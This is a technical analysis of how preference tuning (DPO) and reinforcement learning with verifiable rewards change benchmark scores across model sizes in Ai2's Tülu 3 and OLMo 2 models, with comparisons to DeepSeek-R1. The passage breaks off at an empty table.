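AlpacaEval 2 accounts for 47% of DPO's average gain at 8B, 59% at 70B and 81% at 405B. On the other eight tests, the average gain is about 3 points at 8B, 2 points at 70B and half a point at 405B. So DPO improved chat scores at every size, but its gains on tasks with checkable answers mostly shrank as model size increased.

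The shrinkage comes entirely from MATH, GSM8K and IFEval, the skills that Ai2 targeted most directly. On the five tests below them in the table, the mean change was −0.7 points at 8B and +1.0 at both larger sizes. These changes are small, and at least one depends on how Ai2 scored the answers. *Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-405B*, Ai2's model card for the largest model, shows the 70B score on BigBenchHard falling by 0.9 points after DPO. The card refers readers to the paper for corrected evaluations, which show a gain of 2.2 points between the same two checkpoints.

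### Chat scores and answer length

In points, the three AlpacaEval gains are close enough for chance to explain the differences, given 805 prompts. In log-odds they fall as size increases:

| AlpacaEval 2 | 8B | 70B | 405B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate before and after DPO | 12.4 → 33.5 | 26.3 → 49.6 | 30.4 → 49.8 |
| Gain in log-odds | 1.27 | 1.01 | 0.82 |

The trend was the opposite when Ai2 applied the Tülu 2 recipe to the same Llama 3.1 base models, where the log-odds gain on the same test was larger at 70B than at 8B. Since the base models and the test are the same, the direction of the trend must depend on the recipe, including the SFT stage before DPO.

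The 70B and 405B models also finish with nearly equal win rates against GPT-4 Turbo, at about half each. Perhaps both came close to the quality of the best answers in the preference data, as judged by GPT-4, and had little more to learn from them, but two models are too few to tell.

It isn't clear whether DPO lengthened the larger models' answers more, as it did in Tülu 2, because Lambert and colleagues' tables of scores by stage don't include answer lengths. AlpacaEval 2 corrects for length, so padding alone probably doesn't explain gains as large as 20 points, and the length normalisation in Tülu 3's DPO should make answers grow less than in Tülu 2. Readers could measure this directly by running the released checkpoints on the AlpacaEval prompts.

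### Saturation explains only part of the decline

Saturation, the ceiling effect seen on AlpacaEval in Tülu 2, is the obvious explanation for smaller gains in larger models. The share of errors that DPO removed helps to check this:

| | 8B | 70B | 405B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K before and after DPO | 76.2 → 84.3 | 91.1 → 93.5 | 93.6 → 94.2 |
| Share of errors removed | 34% | 27% | 9% |
| IFEval before and after DPO | 72.8 → 81.1 | 82.1 → 82.6 | 82.4 → 85.0 |
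| Share of errors removed | 31% | 3% | 15% |
| MATH before and after DPO | 31.5 → 42.0 | 53.7 → 62.3 | 63.4 → 59.9 |
| Share of errors removed | 15% | 19% | errors rose by 10% |

Saturation fits the GSM8K results well. If DPO had removed 34% of errors at every size, the gains would have been 8.1 points at 8B, 3.0 at 70B and 2.2 at 405B, so most of the decline between 8B and 70B is due to the larger model having fewer errors to fix. The actual gain at 405B was 0.6 points, or about eight questions, which is too few to distinguish from no gain. The roughly 80 problems that the 405B model still got wrong after SFT are probably the hardest in the test, and some may have faulty reference answers.

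On IFEval, the 70B and 405B models started DPO with almost the same score, and therefore almost the same room to improve, but the 70B model gained 0.5 points and the 405B model gained 2.6. That difference could be chance. There is stronger evidence against explaining the gains by room to improve in the results on IFEval-OOD, a test that Lambert and colleagues built from 52 kinds of constraint that are not in IFEval. After DPO, the 8B model's score rose from 17.6 to 23.9, while the 70B model's went from 26.8 to 26.4, even though the 70B model was failing almost three quarters of the test and still had room to improve.

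The training data is a better explanation for the 8B model's larger IFEval gain. Ai2 used the Persona IF pairs at 8B but not at 70B, which accounts for part, and perhaps most, of the difference. In Ai2's experiments, these pairs clearly raised IFEval scores, whereas adding about 26,000 other instruction-following pairs, whose chosen answers a program had verified, raised them by only 1 point. Adding Persona IF to the rest of the 8B mix lowered the overall average slightly, from 62.27 to 61.99, but Ai2 kept it to improve instruction following.

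The decline with size also depends on the tests used. Ai2 did not look at scores on several tests during development. Lambert and colleagues pair five of these unseen tests with five development tests of the same skills. DPO improved the average on the development tests by 3.4 points at 8B and 2.4 at 70B. On the unseen tests, the gain was larger at 70B (3.4 points) than at 8B (2.0). But this reversal is due to BigCodeBench, a programming test of which Ai2 used only the 148 hardest problems. The 70B model gained 10.8 points there, or 16 problems. Without that test, the gains on unseen tests are 3.0 points at 8B and about 1.5 at 70B, similar to the pattern on the development tests.

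### What else changed with size

The 8B and 70B mixes share 251,519 pairs. The 8B model also trained on 19,890 Persona IF pairs, and the 70B model also trained on 82,783 pairs with WildChat prompts that Ai2 had not used for SFT. WildChat is a collection of real conversations with chatbots.

| DPO setting | 8B | 70B | 405B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference pairs | 271,409 | 334,302 | separate mix |
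| Persona IF pairs | yes | no | see text |
| WildChat prompts not used in SFT | no | yes | see text |
| Learning rate | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 2 × 10⁻⁷ | 2 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Pairs per update | 128 | 128 | 256 |
| β | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Passes over the data | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Ai2 released the 405B mix as a separate dataset. Lambert and colleagues break down the 8B and 70B mixes by source, but not the 405B mix. They describe the 405B recipe as very similar to the smaller models' recipes, apart from the RLVR data. The dataset's contents could show whether Persona IF pairs contributed to the 405B model's 2.6-point gain on IFEval.

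Ai2 also tuned its data mixes more thoroughly for the smaller models. It ran most of the data experiments at 8B, then picked the mixes for 8B and 70B that gave the best average on the development tests. Computing costs ruled out a similar search at 405B. Choosing the best of many runs makes the gain from a training stage look larger, partly because some of the best run's lead is luck. This raises the 8B gains most and the 405B gains least, so the measured gains would shrink with size even if DPO worked equally well on all three models.

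How much tuning can matter is clear from a test of learning rates at 70B. Ai2 ran DPO from an older SFT checkpoint with two preference mixes, an earlier one and the final one:

| Average score at 70B | Learning rate 5 × 10⁻⁷ | Learning rate 2 × 10⁻⁷ |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier mix | 72.74 | 71.17 |
| Final mix | 71.14 | 74.35 |

With the final mix, lowering the learning rate raised the average by 3.2 points, from 71.14 to 74.35. By comparison, the whole DPO stage added 3.6 points to the released 70B model's average over twelve tests. If Ai2 had kept the 8B learning rate for the 70B model, DPO might have appeared to do very little at the larger size, and someone could have concluded that large models don't need preference tuning.

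With the earlier mix, the same cut in learning rate lowered the average by 1.6 points, and even lower rates didn't help. The better mix therefore depends on the learning rate, with the earlier one scoring 1.6 points higher at the higher rate and the final one 3.2 points higher at the lower rate. Some of this may be random variation like that seen between the 70B SFT runs, but that would make model sizes just as hard to compare.

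Larger models also received gentler training. The learning rate multiplied by the number of updates gives a crude measure of how hard DPO pushes a model. The 8B model had about 2,100 updates and the 70B model about 2,600 at less than half the rate, so the product for the 70B model is about half that for the 8B. If the 405B mix is as large as the 70B mix, the bigger batches halve the product again. Lambert and colleagues followed earlier practice in using lower learning rates for larger models, which they describe as a "lighter touch". The measure is too crude to compare models of different sizes exactly, but the log-odds gains on AlpacaEval also shrink from 8B to 70B to 405B. Gentler training could explain that decline as well as model size could.

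### Better answers for stronger models

DPO on Ai2's final mixes scored higher than DPO on UltraFeedback, by 1.8 points at 8B and 3.3 at 70B. Lambert and colleagues suggest that the advantage is larger at 70B because most of UltraFeedback's answers come from models weaker than Ai2's 70B model. A strong model presumably learns little from a pair when both answers are worse than what it would write itself.

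One Ai2 experiment supports the idea that the answers matter. Ai2 took the prompts from UltraFeedback and two other preference datasets, generated new answers with its own pool of models and had them rated again. Models trained on the new versions performed better than those trained on the originals. But this doesn't show that the benefit grows with model size, and other factors complicate the comparison between 1.8 and 3.3 points. The 70B mix had about 63,000 more pairs than the 8B mix, and Ai2 found that adding new prompts improves DPO. At 70B, the advantage of one mix over another also depends on the learning rate. The explanation is plausible, but a proper test would train both sizes on the same two datasets and tune the learning rate for each.

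### The fall in MATH at 405B

If strong models need strong answers, the problem should be worst at 405B. DPO lowered the 405B model's score most on MATH, from 63.4 to 59.9, which is below the 62.3 that the 70B model reached after DPO. The drop is more than three times its standard error, so the sample of problems can't explain it. Saturation can't explain it either, because the model was still getting more than a third of the problems wrong before DPO.

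The preference data may be part of the cause. After SFT, the 405B model already scored slightly higher on MATH than the finished 70B Tülu 3 model. Most models in Ai2's pool were far smaller, so many of the chosen solutions to hard problems may have been worse than the 405B model's own. This would affect GSM8K less, since small models solve most primary school problems correctly, and the 405B model did hold its score there.

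Formatting is another possible explanation, and results from the smaller models point towards it. MATH scores rose sharply at 8B and 70B, but scores on DeepMind Mathematics, one of the unseen tests, changed by only +0.7 and −0.3. Lambert and colleagues found that their models used LaTeX, the typesetting code that MATH often requires, even on the DeepMind problems, which don't call for it. This often disrupted the models' working and also caused the marking program to miss answers. Scores on both tests therefore depend partly on presentation, and DPO may have made the 405B model present its answers in a way that the MATH marking program handles badly. The model regained more than 5 points within 25 steps of RLVR, which is easier to explain if DPO had changed how it presented answers than if it had removed mathematical ability.

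The learning rate and batch size may also be responsible, since Ai2 had little opportunity to tune them at this size. Testing them would take a lot of compute, but checking whether the answer format is responsible would be easy. A reader could collect the problems that the 405B model solved after SFT and missed after DPO, and count how many of the new answers contain the correct result in a form that the program failed to recognise.

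## Tülu 3: reinforcement learning at 8B, 70B and 405B

Ai2 introduced RLVR with Tülu 3, as a final stage after DPO. *Scaling the Tülu 3 post-training recipes* (2025), Ai2's announcement of the 405B model, says that RLVR improved MATH scores more at 405B than at 70B or 8B, and likens this to findings in the DeepSeek-R1 report. Ai2 (2025) repeated the claim in its February newsletter. The published scores do show a much larger gain at 405B, but DPO had lowered the 405B model's MATH score by 3.5 points, so part of the gain only recovered that loss.

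### How RLVR works

Each round of training has five steps:

1. The model writes an answer to a training prompt, drawing each token at random according to its own probabilities.
2. A program checks the answer. A correct answer earns a reward of 10 and a wrong one earns 0. An answer that reaches the length limit without finishing costs 10.
3. The training code subtracts a penalty that grows as the model moves away from the DPO checkpoint.
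4. A second network, the value model, estimates how much reward to expect at each point in the answer.
5. The algorithm, PPO (proximal policy optimization), makes tokens more likely if they led to more reward than the value model expected, and less likely if they led to less.

Apart from the cost of unfinished answers, the objective is

$$\max_{\pi_\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\left[v(x, y)\right] - \beta\, \text{KL}\left[\pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\right],$$

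where $v(x, y)$ is the reward of 10 or 0 and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the DPO checkpoint. The KL divergence measures how far the trained model's probabilities have moved from those of the checkpoint. It is zero at the start. The constant β sets the price of moving. With β = 0.05, a KL divergence of 4 costs 0.2 points of reward, and the model earns that back if it solves an additional 2% of the problems. Lambert and colleagues chose the reward of 10 after pilot experiments and did not tune it further.

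The value model makes rewards comparable between easy and hard problems. If the model being trained solves a problem 80% of the time, the expected reward is 8. A correct answer then beats the expectation by 2, and a wrong one falls short by 8. The difference between the actual and expected reward is called the advantage. When the model solves a problem every time, the advantage is about zero, so there is nothing to learn from it.

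PPO also limits how much the model can change in response to one batch of answers. Let $r_t$ be the probability of a token under the current model divided by its probability under the model that wrote the answer, and let $A_t$ be the advantage. PPO maximises the average of

$$\min\left(r_t A_t,\; \text{clip}(r_t,\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\, A_t\right),$$

where "clip" means that values outside the range count as the nearest end of it. Ai2 set ε to 0.2. Once a token with a positive advantage has become 20% more likely, making it likelier still brings no benefit until the model has written new answers.

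For the 8B and 70B models, Ai2 used 29,946 prompts: 7,473 from the GSM8K training set, 7,500 from the MATH training set and 14,973 instructions with constraints like those in IFEval. The maths prompts include worked examples, as the tests do, and the program that checks MATH answers extracts them the same way as the test's scoring program. A model can therefore get more reward by solving more problems or by putting its answers where the program can extract them.

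Two of Lambert and colleagues' pilot experiments matter for comparing sizes. In one, they started RLVR on GSM8K from a DPO checkpoint and from the weaker SFT checkpoint before it. Both runs reached the same reward on the training problems, but the SFT run had to move further from its starting point. The stronger start usually gave better test scores. In the other experiment, they lowered β so that models could move further, and the average score over all tests mostly fell, which they call overoptimisation.

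### Stage gains at three sizes

The table covers the same nine tests as the DPO table above. It leaves out safety scores, which fell slightly at 8B and 70B and rose at 405B.

| RLVR stage gain | 8B | 70B | 405B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | +1.7 | +0.7 | +7.4 |
| GSM8K | +3.3 | 0.0 | +1.3 |
| IFEval | +1.3 | +0.6 | +1.0 |
| AlpacaEval 2 (length-corrected) | +1.0 | +0.2 | +1.6 |
| MMLU | −0.5 | −0.2 | +0.4 |
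| PopQA | −0.2 | +0.2 | +0.1 |
| BigBenchHard | +0.3 | +0.2 | −0.2 |
| HumanEval | 0.0 | 0.0 | −1.3 |
| HumanEval+ | +0.6 | −0.4 | −1.0 |
| Average | +0.8 | +0.1 | +1.0 |

RLVR added much less than DPO at every size. At 405B, four fifths of RLVR's average gain came from MATH. On the other eight tests, the 8B model gained the most, averaging 0.7 points compared with 0.2 at 405B.

On MATH, the gain falls from 8B to 70B and then jumps at 405B, so "more at a larger scale" rests only on the 405B result. That gain is about 370 of the test's 5,000 problems, far too many to be due to chance, while the 70B gain of about 35 problems could be due to chance. On IFEval, which has 541 prompts, the gains at 8B, 70B and 405B are seven, three and five prompts, too close to show a difference between sizes.

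The 70B model gained least on each of the first four tests. A simple explanation is that RLVR hardly changed it, since its KL divergence stayed well below 1 for the whole run. Ai2 had first tried a higher learning rate, but the KL divergence shot up and the average score dropped. The 70B results are therefore weak evidence of how much RLVR could do for a model of that size. Lambert and colleagues instead explain the 70B model's GSM8K result by saturation, since it already scored 93.5. But the 405B model started higher, at 94.2, and still gained 1.3 points, or 17 questions, even though its RLVR run contained no GSM8K problems. That gain may be luck.

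RLVR seems to have taught the 8B model some mathematics beyond the format of MATH. On DeepMind Mathematics, an unseen test that DPO had hardly affected, RLVR added 2.4 points at 8B, slightly more than on MATH, and 0.4 at 70B. On IFEval-OOD, another unseen test, it added 0.4 points at 8B and 1.4 at 70B. The average gain over all five unseen tests was only 0.5 points at 8B, where the model lost points in reasoning and programming, and zero at 70B. Lambert and colleagues compared training stages on unseen tests only at these two sizes. Running DeepMind Mathematics on the 405B checkpoints could help explain the 7.4-point gain on MATH at that size.

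### Two ways to calculate the MATH gain

| MATH | 8B | 70B | 405B |
|---|---|---|---|
| After SFT | 31.5 | 53.7 | 63.4 |
| After DPO | 42.0 | 62.3 | 59.9 |
| After RLVR | 43.7 | 63.0 | 67.3 |
| Gain from DPO to final model | +1.7 | +0.7 | +7.4 |
| Gain from SFT to final model | +12.2 | +9.3 | +3.9 |

The last two rows show that the 405B model gained the most over its DPO checkpoint but the least over its SFT checkpoint. Gains over the SFT checkpoint shrink with each increase in model size.

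The "gain from DPO" row measures what RLVR added to the DPO checkpoint, which is what Ai2's claim is about. The "gain from SFT" row measures what DPO and RLVR added together, which matters more to someone deciding whether a large model needs these stages at all. At 405B, RLVR added 7.4 points to the DPO checkpoint. Of these, 3.5 restored what DPO had removed, whether through weak example solutions, a change in formatting or untuned settings, and the other 3.9 were a gain over the SFT checkpoint.

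A training stage can produce a larger gain just because it starts from a weaker checkpoint. In Ai2's pilot experiment, runs from the SFT and DPO checkpoints reached the same training reward, so the run that started lower gained more. If MATH test scores also ended up equal, RLVR applied directly to the SFT checkpoints would add about 12 points at 8B and 4 at 405B. The gain would then shrink with model size, the reverse of the trend Ai2 reported. This is speculative because the pilot used GSM8K, and the run from the stronger checkpoint usually did better on the test. Running RLVR from the released SFT checkpoints would settle the question, though few groups could afford to do so at 405B.

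Ai2's claim still holds after one fair adjustment, which is to measure each model's gain from its best earlier checkpoint. That checkpoint was DPO for the 8B and 70B models and SFT for the 405B model. The gains are then 1.7 points at 8B, 0.7 at 70B and 3.9 at 405B, so the largest model still gains the most. Its lead over the 8B model shrinks from 5.7 points to 2.2, which is less than two standard errors if all the scores are treated as independent.

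Lambert and colleagues report that the 405B model gained over 5 points in the first 25 updates, which took it past its SFT score. The remaining 50 updates added at most another 2.4 points. This fast recovery is only weak evidence that the damage from DPO was easy to repair, because most training runs improve fastest at the beginning.

### What else changed with size

| RLVR setting | 8B | 70B | 405B |
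|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts | 29,946, mixed | 29,946, mixed | 7,500, MATH only |
| Learning rate | 3 × 10⁻⁷ | 1 × 10⁻⁷ | 1 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Answers per batch | 224 | 640 | 1,856 |
| Answers planned | 100,000 | 400,000 | 300,000 |
| β | 0.05 | 0.07 or 0.7 | 0.05 |
| Checkpoint released | best on MATH and IFEval | earlier than the last | last one saved |
| GPU-hours | 520 | 2,880 | 11,776 |

The prompts are the most important difference, because Ai2 trained the 405B model on the same skill for which it reported the large gain. Lambert and colleagues dropped the GSM8K problems because the model had nearly mastered them, and the instruction-following prompts because they had not helped much in early runs. In its announcement, Ai2 also hypothesises that larger models are better suited to complex tasks that need specialised data. One model is weak evidence for this hypothesis, and near mastery of GSM8K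 explains the choice of prompts well enough.

By a rough count, the 405B model trained on more answers to MATH problems than the 8B and 70B models did. Ai2 stopped the 405B run after 75 updates because it had reached the limits of its computing budget. By then the model had generated about 139,000 answers, less than half the planned number. All of them were to MATH problems, and it had answered each problem 18 or 19 times. The smaller models trained on a mixed set, in which only a quarter of the prompts come from MATH. At the planned run lengths, the 8B model would have generated about 25,000 answers to MATH problems and the 70B model about 100,000, and their released checkpoints date from before the end of their runs.

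Other settings worked against the 405B model. It trained on 75 batches, compared with up to about 450 at 8B and 625 at 70B, and its learning rate was a third of the 8B model's. The learning rate multiplied by the number of batches, the same crude measure used for DPO, is about 18 times as large at 8B as at 405B if the full 8B run is counted. The 405B model gained the most despite having so few updates, which gives some support to Ai2's claim, but a quick repair of what DPO had damaged would produce the same result.

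Ai2 also chose checkpoints differently at 8B and 405B. At 8B, it tried two DPO models as starting points and several values of β, tested the results every 100 updates and released the checkpoint with the best scores on MATH and IFEval. This method favours large gains on the tests being compared. Some 8B runs reached 89.4 on GSM8K, a gain of 5.1 points instead of 3.3, and some reached 84.8 on IFEval, a gain of 3.7 instead of 1.3, but Ai2 passed over these models because they tended to do worse elsewhere. At 405B, it had no such choice and took the last checkpoint saved. (The paper also says that all three models come from checkpoints before the end of their runs, which can be true if the 405B run continued after the last save.) The difference in selection favours the 8B model, so it can't explain why the 405B model gained more.

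The value model may also have handicapped the larger models. Ai2 used an 8B value model for the 405B run to save compute. The 70B run probably used one too, since Ai2 initialized its value models from a reward model and lists the same 8B reward model for all sizes. An 8B model may be poor at judging whether a much larger model's partial solution will succeed. In the pilot experiments, how the value model was initialized affected both GSM8K and average scores, so the value model's quality probably matters.

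The paper gives β at 70B as 0.07 in the table of settings but 0.7 in the text. (It also gives the warm-up ratio, which governs how gradually the learning rate rises at the start, as both 0.07 and 0.1.) The difference matters because a high β could explain the 70B model's very small KL divergence. With β = 0.07, a KL divergence of 1 lowers the reward by 0.07 points, which the model can offset by solving another 0.7% of the problems. With β = 0.7, it would have to solve another 7%. Lambert and colleagues think the low learning rate probably kept the model close to its starting point. If β was 0.7, the KL penalty may have done so instead, and the small gains at 70B would be partly due to a β fourteen times as high as at the other two sizes.

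The paper and the model card also give different settings for the 405B run. According to the paper, Ai2 made one pass over each batch of answers and limited answers to 1,024 tokens. The model card lists four passes and a limit of 2,048 tokens. Four passes allow more learning from the same answers, so someone trying to reproduce the 405B gain would first need to find out which settings Ai2 used.

The 405B run used about 23 times as many GPU-hours as the 8B run and four times as many as the 70B run. (A GPU-hour is one hour of work by one of the chips used for training.) However, it used the fewest GPU-hours per billion parameters, at 29, compared with 41 for the 70B run and 65 for the 8B run. RLVR raised the MATH score by about 3.3 points per thousand GPU-hours at 8B, 0.2 at 70B and 0.6 at 405B. These figures cover only the final runs. Ai2 did most of its exploratory work at 8B, so including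 that work would make the small model look less efficient.

### Answer length during training

Lambert and colleagues plot the mean answer length over the course of each final run but don't report the values in the text. The 8B and 70B plots track answers to GSM8K training problems, while the 405B plot comes from a run on MATH. MATH's competition problems need longer solutions than GSM8K's primary school arithmetic at any model size, so comparing the curves can't show whether RLVR lengthens answers more at 405B. Testing that would require giving all the DPO and final checkpoints the same problems and counting tokens.

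The training set-up left little room for answers to get longer. They were limited to 2,048 tokens, or 1,024 at 405B if the paper is right, and an answer left unfinished at the limit received a penalty as large as the reward for a correct one. RLVR also did not reward length directly, so a longer answer helped only if the extra working made it more likely to be correct.

### The comparison with DeepSeek-R1

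*DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes a much larger experiment. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, applied reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards to a base model with 671 billion parameters, without SFT or DPO beforehand. During training, the model, called DeepSeek-R1-Zero, improved from 15.6% to 77.9% on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for high school students. Its answers grew steadily longer, to hundreds and then thousands of tokens, and it reexamined its own reasoning more often.

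As with Tülu, reinforcement learning on maths problems helped a very large model, but without the same training on smaller models, the result doesn't show that the gain grows with size. DeepSeek released smaller reasoning models alongside R1, but it made them by distillation, which means training them on the large model's outputs, so their scores don't measure the effect of reinforcement learning at those sizes.

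The two runs also differ in almost everything except the kind of reward:

| | Tülu 3 405B | DeepSeek-R1-Zero |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | DPO checkpoint | base model |
| Algorithm | PPO | GRPO |
| Updates | 75 | 10,400 |
| Answers written | about 139,000 | about 5.3 million |
| Longest answer allowed (tokens) | 1,024 or 2,048 | 32,768, later 65,536 |
| β | 0.05 | 0.001 |

DeepSeek's model wrote 38 times as many answers, and each could be at least sixteen times as long. It is also unclear where the model ranks by size, because its base model is a mixture of experts that uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token. It is larger than Llama 405B by total parameters but smaller than the 70B model by parameters in use.

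To build the finished R1, DeepSeek alternated supervised finetuning and reinforcement learning on the same base model, and it published scores for the checkpoints in between. The first round of reinforcement learning raised the AIME score by 15.0 points, from 59.0 to 74.0, and the last raised it by 1.7 points, from 78.1 to 79.8. DeepSeek attributes the small second gain to the amount of reasoning training that came before it. The model size was constant, but the rounds used different data, so they are not a clean comparison. They still illustrate that the starting checkpoint can affect how much a training stage gains as much as any difference between the Tülu sizes.

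### A new algorithm at 8B

DeepSeek's algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), works without a value model. For each prompt, the model writes a group of answers, and the average reward of the group serves as the expected reward. If the rewards are $r_1, \dots, r_G$, the advantage of answer *i* is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)},$$

where "std" is the standard deviation. Suppose that 4 of 16 answers are correct and earn 10 each. The mean is 2.5 and the standard deviation 4.33, so each correct answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. GRPO then uses clipping as PPO does, along with a KL penalty.

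According to *DeepSeek-R1*, a value model is usually about as large as the model being trained, so it adds a lot of memory and computation. Its task is also hard, because it must predict from a partial answer whether the final result will be correct. GRPO avoids both problems but has to generate several answers to every prompt, and a group provides no training signal if its answers are all right or all wrong. If a model solves a problem 95% of the time, 44% of its groups of 16 answers will be entirely correct. At a success rate of 60%, almost none will be. This also explains why the 405B model had little left to learn from GSM8K.

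Ai2 later replaced PPO with GRPO at 8B and released the result as Tülu 3.1. It started from the same DPO checkpoint as before and used the same mixed set of prompts. The scores come from the model card, Ai2's *Llama-3.1-Tulu-3.1-8B*:

| 8B model | After DPO | Tülu 3 (PPO) | Tülu 3.1 (GRPO) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 42.0 | 43.7 (+1.7) | 47.8 (+5.8) |
| GSM8K | 84.3 | 87.6 (+3.3) | 90.0 (+5.7) |
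| IFEval | 81.1 | 82.4 (+1.3) | 83.9 (+2.8) |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 33.5 | 34.5 (+1.0) | 34.9 (+1.4) |
| MMLU | 68.7 | 68.2 (−0.5) | 69.5 (+0.8) |
| Average of 12 tests | 64.4 | 64.8 (+0.4) | 66.3 (+1.9) |

The gain on MATH more than tripled, and the average gain rose almost fivefold despite a lower safety score. These improvements can't all be attributed to GRPO, because Ai2 also tuned the settings further. It raised the learning rate from 3 × 10⁻⁷ to 5 × 10⁻⁷ and kept it constant rather than letting it decline, lowered β from 0.05 to 0.01, and removed the penalty for unfinished answers. The new run was also far longer. By the released checkpoint, the model had generated 1,474,560 answers, about fifteen times the number planned for the PPO run. A low β had tended to harm the average score in the pilot experiments with PPO, but here the average improved, so the earlier finding may not apply to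 other settings.

Changing the recipe at 8B affected MATH scores almost as much as model size appeared to. With PPO at both sizes, RLVR added 5.7 points more at 405B than at 8B. When Tülu 3.1 replaces the older 8B model, the difference shrinks to 1.6 points, which could be due to chance if all the scores are treated as independent. The 405B model's lead is clearer in the share of errors RLVR removed, which was 18% at 405B and 10% at 8B. From SFT to the final model, however, Tülu 3.1 8B gained 16.3 points and the 405B model gained 3.9.

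This comparison is unfair to the 405B model, which had a short run, little tuning and an undersized value model. It might have gained more than 7.4 points with the newer recipe, and Lambert and colleagues suggest using GRPO at that size to avoid needing a value model. But the Tülu 3.1 card lists the original PPO models at 70B and 405B, so this series has the newer recipe only at 8B.

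## OLMo 2 Instruct: the stages from 1B to 32B

For OLMo 2, Ai2 applied the Tülu 3 recipe to its own base models, so the pretraining data and token counts are public for all four sizes (1B, 7B, 13B and 32B). DPO's average gain grew with model size, whereas in Tülu 3 it shrank. RLVR's gains were more closely related to the number of training rounds than to model size.

### The base models

| Base model | 1B | 7B | 13B | 32B |
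|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training tokens (trillions) | 4.05 | 4.05 | 5.6 | 6.6 |
| Passes over the main training text | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.3 | 1.6 |
| Tokens per parameter | 2,800 | 550 | 410 | 200 |
| Runs in the last phase (tokens) | one of 50B | three of 50B | three of 100B, one of 300B | three of 100B, one of 300B |
| GSM8K before post-training | 43.8 | 67.5 | 75.1 | 78.8 |

Tokens per parameter are calculated from the parameter counts implied by Walsh and colleagues' figures for training compute, which put the 1B model at about 1.4 billion parameters. The two largest models trained on more tokens, but the extra tokens were mostly repeated text, since the main collection has only 3.9 trillion. They still trained on far fewer tokens per parameter, and the 32B model would have needed about 92 trillion tokens to match the 1B model's ratio. A large model trained on few tokens for its size may have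 more to gain from post-training, which would look like an effect of size.

In the last phase of base-model training, Ai2 switched to a smaller collection of selected web pages, reference works, instruction data and mathematics. For each model of 7B or larger, it did several runs with the data in a different order or amount, then averaged the weights. The 50B-token runs included the maths data once, the 100B-token runs twice and the 300B-token run four times. That data contains the GSM8K training questions, which Ai2 used again in RLVR. The 13B and 32B models had therefore been trained on those questions more times than the smaller models before post-training began.

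A little of this data can raise GSM8K scores more than DPO or RLVR does. In a trial on the 7B model, Walsh and colleagues mixed about 200 million tokens of targeted maths with web text, and the score on a sample of 200 GSM8K questions rose 35 points, from 28.5 to 63.5. The largest GSM8K gain from DPO or RLVR at any OLMo 2 size is 9.3 points. The last phase of pretraining as a whole helped small models most, raising the average base-model score by 37% at 1B, 19% at 7B, 16% at 13B and 12% at 32B. The 13B and 32B models had the same last phase, so they are the fairest pair to compare with respect to this part of pretraining.

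### How Ai2 adapted the Tülu 3 recipe

Ai2 made three main changes. It used only permissively licensed models to generate preference answers, except for GPT-4o, which also remained the judge. It generated new on-policy data with early OLMo 2 SFT models, separately for 7B and 13B, so the two sizes trained on different answers. It also extended RLVR to several rounds for some models.

| | 1B | 7B | 13B | 32B |
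|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT prompts | 866,138 | 939,104 | 939,104 | 866,138 |
| SFT learning rate | – | 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 4 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Preference prompts | – | 366,700 | 377,700 | – |
| DPO learning rate | – | 1 × 10⁻⁶ | 8 × 10⁻⁷ | 2 × 10⁻⁶ |
| RLVR algorithm | GRPO | PPO | PPO | GRPO |
| Value model | none | 7B | 13B | none |
| RLVR rounds | 2 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| RLVR learning rate | – | 4 × 10⁻⁷ | 3 × 10⁻⁷ | 5 × 10⁻⁷ |
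| β in RLVR | – | 0.05 or 0.07 | 0.1, 0.03, 0.1 | 0.1 or 0.01 |

Dashes mark values missing from the paper. For the 7B model, the paper gives β as 0.07 in the text and 0.05 in a table. For the 32B model, it gives 0.1, but the training command in Ai2's model card, *OLMo 2 0325 32B Instruct*, has 0.01. The paper doesn't mention the 1B model's second round of RLVR. The source for that is Ai2's model card *OLMo 2 0425 1B Instruct*, which lists a checkpoint called RLVR1 as the starting point of the final model.

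Ai2 developed the 7B and 13B models together, using the same SFT data and PPO. It post-trained the 32B and 1B models later, using filtered SFT data and GRPO. The 1B and 7B models therefore differ in recipe as well as size, as do the 13B and 32B models. The recipes for 7B and 13B are more similar, as are those for 1B and 32B, but the number of RLVR rounds still differs within each pair.

Unlike the 405B Tülu model with its undersized value model, the 7B and 13B OLMo models each had one of their own size.

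### Scores after each stage

| Model | Stage | Average | MATH | GSM8K | IFEval | AlpacaEval 2 | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | SFT | 36.9 | 13.2 | 52.1 | 50.5 | 2.4 | 93.2 |
| | DPO | 40.6 | 14.1 | 59.0 | 67.1 | 9.5 | 89.9 |
| | RLVR | 42.7 | 20.7 | 68.3 | 70.1 | 9.1 | 87.6 |
| 7B | SFT | 51.4 | 25.3 | 74.6 | 66.9 | 10.2 | 94.6 |
| | DPO | 55.9 | 30.3 | 82.6 | 73.0 | 27.9 | 93.7 |
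| | RLVR | 56.5 | 32.5 | 85.1 | 72.3 | 29.1 | 93.3 |
| 13B | SFT | 56.6 | 29.5 | 76.3 | 68.6 | 11.5 | 94.3 |
| | DPO | 62.0 | 35.2 | 82.3 | 80.2 | 38.3 | 90.3 |
| | RLVR | 63.4 | 39.2 | 87.4 | 82.6 | 39.5 | 89.7 |
| 32B | SFT | 61.7 | 35.9 | 78.4 | 72.4 | 16.9 | 93.8 |
| | DPO | 68.8 | 46.8 | 85.7 | 83.8 | 44.1 | 91.9 |
| | RLVR | 68.8 | 49.7 | 87.6 | 85.6 | 42.8 | 85.9 |

The figures come from Walsh and colleagues. The average also covers BigBenchHard, MMLU, PopQA, DROP (reading comprehension) and TruthfulQA (common misconceptions). It has no programming tests because Ai2 did not target programming in OLMo 2.

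The stage gains follow by subtraction:

| Stage gain | 1B | 7B | 13B | 32B | As size grows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
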